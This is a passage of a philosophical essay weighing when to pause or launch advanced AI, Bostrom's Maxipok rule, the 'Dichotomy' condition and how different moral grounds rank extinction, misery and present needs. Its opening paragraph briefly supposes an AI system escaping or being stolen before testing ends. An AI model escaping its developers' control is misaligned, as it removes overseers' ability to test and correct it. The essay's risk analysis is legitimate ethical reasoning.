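Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. Under many assumptions about risk and progress, the best course in his model is therefore to move quickly until the system exists and then pause briefly before using it. Amodei's remark that a pause made little sense in 2023 relies on a similar idea about learning, though he wants to slow down before the most dangerous systems exist. If a system could escape or be stolen before testing ends, Amodei's approach is safer. Counting on a later pause is also risky, because the pressure to launch will be greatest when the system is ready.

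Someone who counts future generations will accept a much longer pause than someone who relies on learning alone, provided the pause lowers the risk. With a later future worth 1,400, a risk-neutral society won't launch until the risk is below 1 per cent. But even very large stakes don't support a pause that leaves the risk unchanged and ends in the same launch.

The consent objection can apply even when everyone would gain on average. On Bostrom's figures, a launch with a 10 per cent risk of extinction would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 1,260. A contractualist who compares people's prospects in advance would probably permit it. But the launch differs from surgery in an important way, because a patient can refuse an operation and nobody could refuse the launch. In a September poll reported by AP, 64 per cent of Americans thought that AI was developing too fast. The poll wasn't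 about any particular level of risk, but it gives us no reason to assume that people would agree to one.

Bostrom accepts that the best time to launch advanced AI differs from person to person, because people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. If we give extra weight to the interests of the worse off, the best launch date in his model is earlier. This is awkward for the suggestion that caution about other people's risks has the same source as priority for the worst off.

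Whether moral risk aversion favours a slowdown depends on what the slowdown would make more likely. Suppose it would halve the 10 per cent extinction risk but might let a regime take power and create a permanent tyranny. The tyranny is worth −100, extinction 0, and a future in which everything goes well 100, with or without the slowdown. A risk-neutral agent will accept the slowdown if it raises the chance of tyranny by less than 2.5 percentage points. An agent who squares probabilities will accept it below about 2.4 points. Her risk aversion hardly affects the choice because she gives extra weight both to the tyranny and to the extinction that the slowdown would prevent. Under maximin, any chance of tyranny rules out the slowdown, unless a fast launch could also lead to tyranny, in which case maximin favours neither option.

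### Are futures either very good or worthless?

Slowing AI is only one way to improve the long-term future. Besides preventing extinction, we could try to prevent futures of great suffering, improve futures that would go well anyway, or help people who are alive now. Bostrom has suggested that when we act impartially for the good of everyone, we should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. He calls this rule Maxipok.

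*Beyond Existential Risk* tests the rule by dividing the value of an action into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the futures that avoid it. If an action changes these to P′ and K′, and a catastrophe is worth 0, the action adds:

(P′ − P)K + P′(K′ − K)

The term (P′ − P)K is the value of making catastrophe less likely, and P′(K′ − K) is the value of making the other futures better. Suppose P is 0.9 and K is 50 on a scale where the best possible future is worth 100. Removing all existential risk would add 5 units, while turning every surviving future into the best one would add 45. Removing the risk would add more only if K were above 90. The example shows that a future can avoid catastrophe and still leave much of the possible value unrealised, but it doesn't show where an extra pound would do most good, because neither goal is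 fully achievable.

Maxipok would be a good rule if almost every future were either close to the best or close to worthless, and nothing we did could lead to anything in between. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this condition Dichotomy. If it holds, K is already close to 100 and only P is worth changing.

One argument for Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation will improve until it is nearly as good as possible. People may learn what is valuable over time, and as they grow richer and satisfy their own wants, they may spend more of their wealth on moral goals. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that a dictator with permanent power might learn what is valuable and not care, or avoid learning it. Rich people might also spend their money on the wrong moral goals, or on personal goals they can never fully satisfy, such as collecting as much as possible.

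The objection from divided resources seems stronger. If groups with different values divide the future's resources, and only one group uses its share well, the value of the future will depend on how large that share is. A share of 30 per cent might produce about 30 per cent of the best possible value, which is neither worthless nor close to the best. Anyone who accepts Dichotomy has to explain why such a division is very unlikely.

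If Dichotomy is false, longtermists have reason to influence decisions that may become permanent, such as who controls advanced AI, what rights digital minds have and who owns resources in space. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests delaying some of these decisions, for example by temporarily banning claims on space resources or requiring governments to renew major treaties. But influencing these decisions well requires some idea of what a better future would be, and later people may undo our efforts. Preventing extinction avoids the second problem because nobody can reverse an extinction, though survivors may still die out later.

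### How each ground ranks the priorities

In the table below, "misery" means preventing futures of great suffering, and "good futures" means improving futures that would go well anyway. The rankings assume that futures of great suffering are possible but much less likely than extinction, and that equal effort has a similar effect on each danger.

| Ground | Ranking, highest first | Assumption that matters most |
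|---|---|---|
| Large stakes | Extinction, misery, good futures, people now | Dichotomy is true and future lives count |
| Diminishing value | Misery, extinction, people now, good futures | Happiness has a limit and suffering doesn't |
| Option value | Extinction and lasting misery together, good futures, people now | Later people will use their choices well |
| Moral risk aversion | Misery, extinction, people now, good futures | Misery is likely enough to matter |
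| Ambiguity aversion | People now, extinction, misery, good futures | We know least about whether long-term efforts work |
| A benchmark at a decent life | Misery, extinction, people now, good futures | The benchmark isn't the best possible future |
| Harm and consent | People now, misery, extinction, good futures | We aren't causing the danger ourselves |

The ranking based on large stakes depends most on who counts. Greaves and colleagues suppose that £1 billion of grants could reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 per cent. With 100 trillion expected future people, a £10,000 donation then does as much good as saving 10,000 lives, while the same donation to the best charities that help people now saves about four. But if we count only the eight billion people alive today, and assume the catastrophe would kill them all, the donation to reduce AI risk saves 0.8 lives in expectation,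 so helping people now does about five times as much good. If future people do count but Dichotomy is false, improving good futures may become the top priority.

Moral risk aversion gives priority to preventing extinction if misery is unlikely enough, for the reasons in Pettigrew's argument. It also favours helping people now over improving good futures, just as Buchak's risk-averse donor prefers a health programme to a small chance of averting an existential catastrophe. But this preference is weak if a good future is likely. If the chance of a good future is 90 per cent, an agent who squares probabilities still gives an improvement to that future 81 per cent of the weight it would have if the future were certain.

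Ambiguity aversion can raise or lower the priority of reducing extinction risk, depending on what is unknown. Suppose that survival is worth 100, that the risk of extinction is between 1 and 10 per cent, and that a programme would certainly halve it. The programme raises the lowest expected value from 90 to 95, a gain of 5, whereas someone who used a best guess of 4 per cent would value it at 2. Uncertainty about the size of the risk therefore makes reducing it a higher priority. But if nobody knew whether the programme would halve the risk or have no effect, the lowest expected value would stay at 90, and a health programme with a small but reliable benefit would come first.

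Those who reason from harm and consent give preventing extinction higher priority when people are creating the danger. A company that builds a dangerous AI system has a duty to the people it endangers, which it can't discharge by giving money to a hospital. A donor who had no part in building the system has no such duty, and if she compares claims one by one, she may give priority to patients who need help now. Future people who would live in misery could also have a complaint against us, but people who never exist could not.

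Greaves and colleagues accept that extinction might not be so bad if we care about making people happy but not about creating happy people, if suffering counts for more than happiness, or if future lives will be bad overall. But they argue that people with these views should still give priority to the long term, because AI systems may have great influence and last indefinitely, so giving them the right values could improve life for whoever exists. On this argument, people who disagree about extinction can support some of the same work on AI. They may still disagree about which work, because a method that reliably makes an AI system obey its owner could prevent extinction but also help a dictator stay in power for ever.
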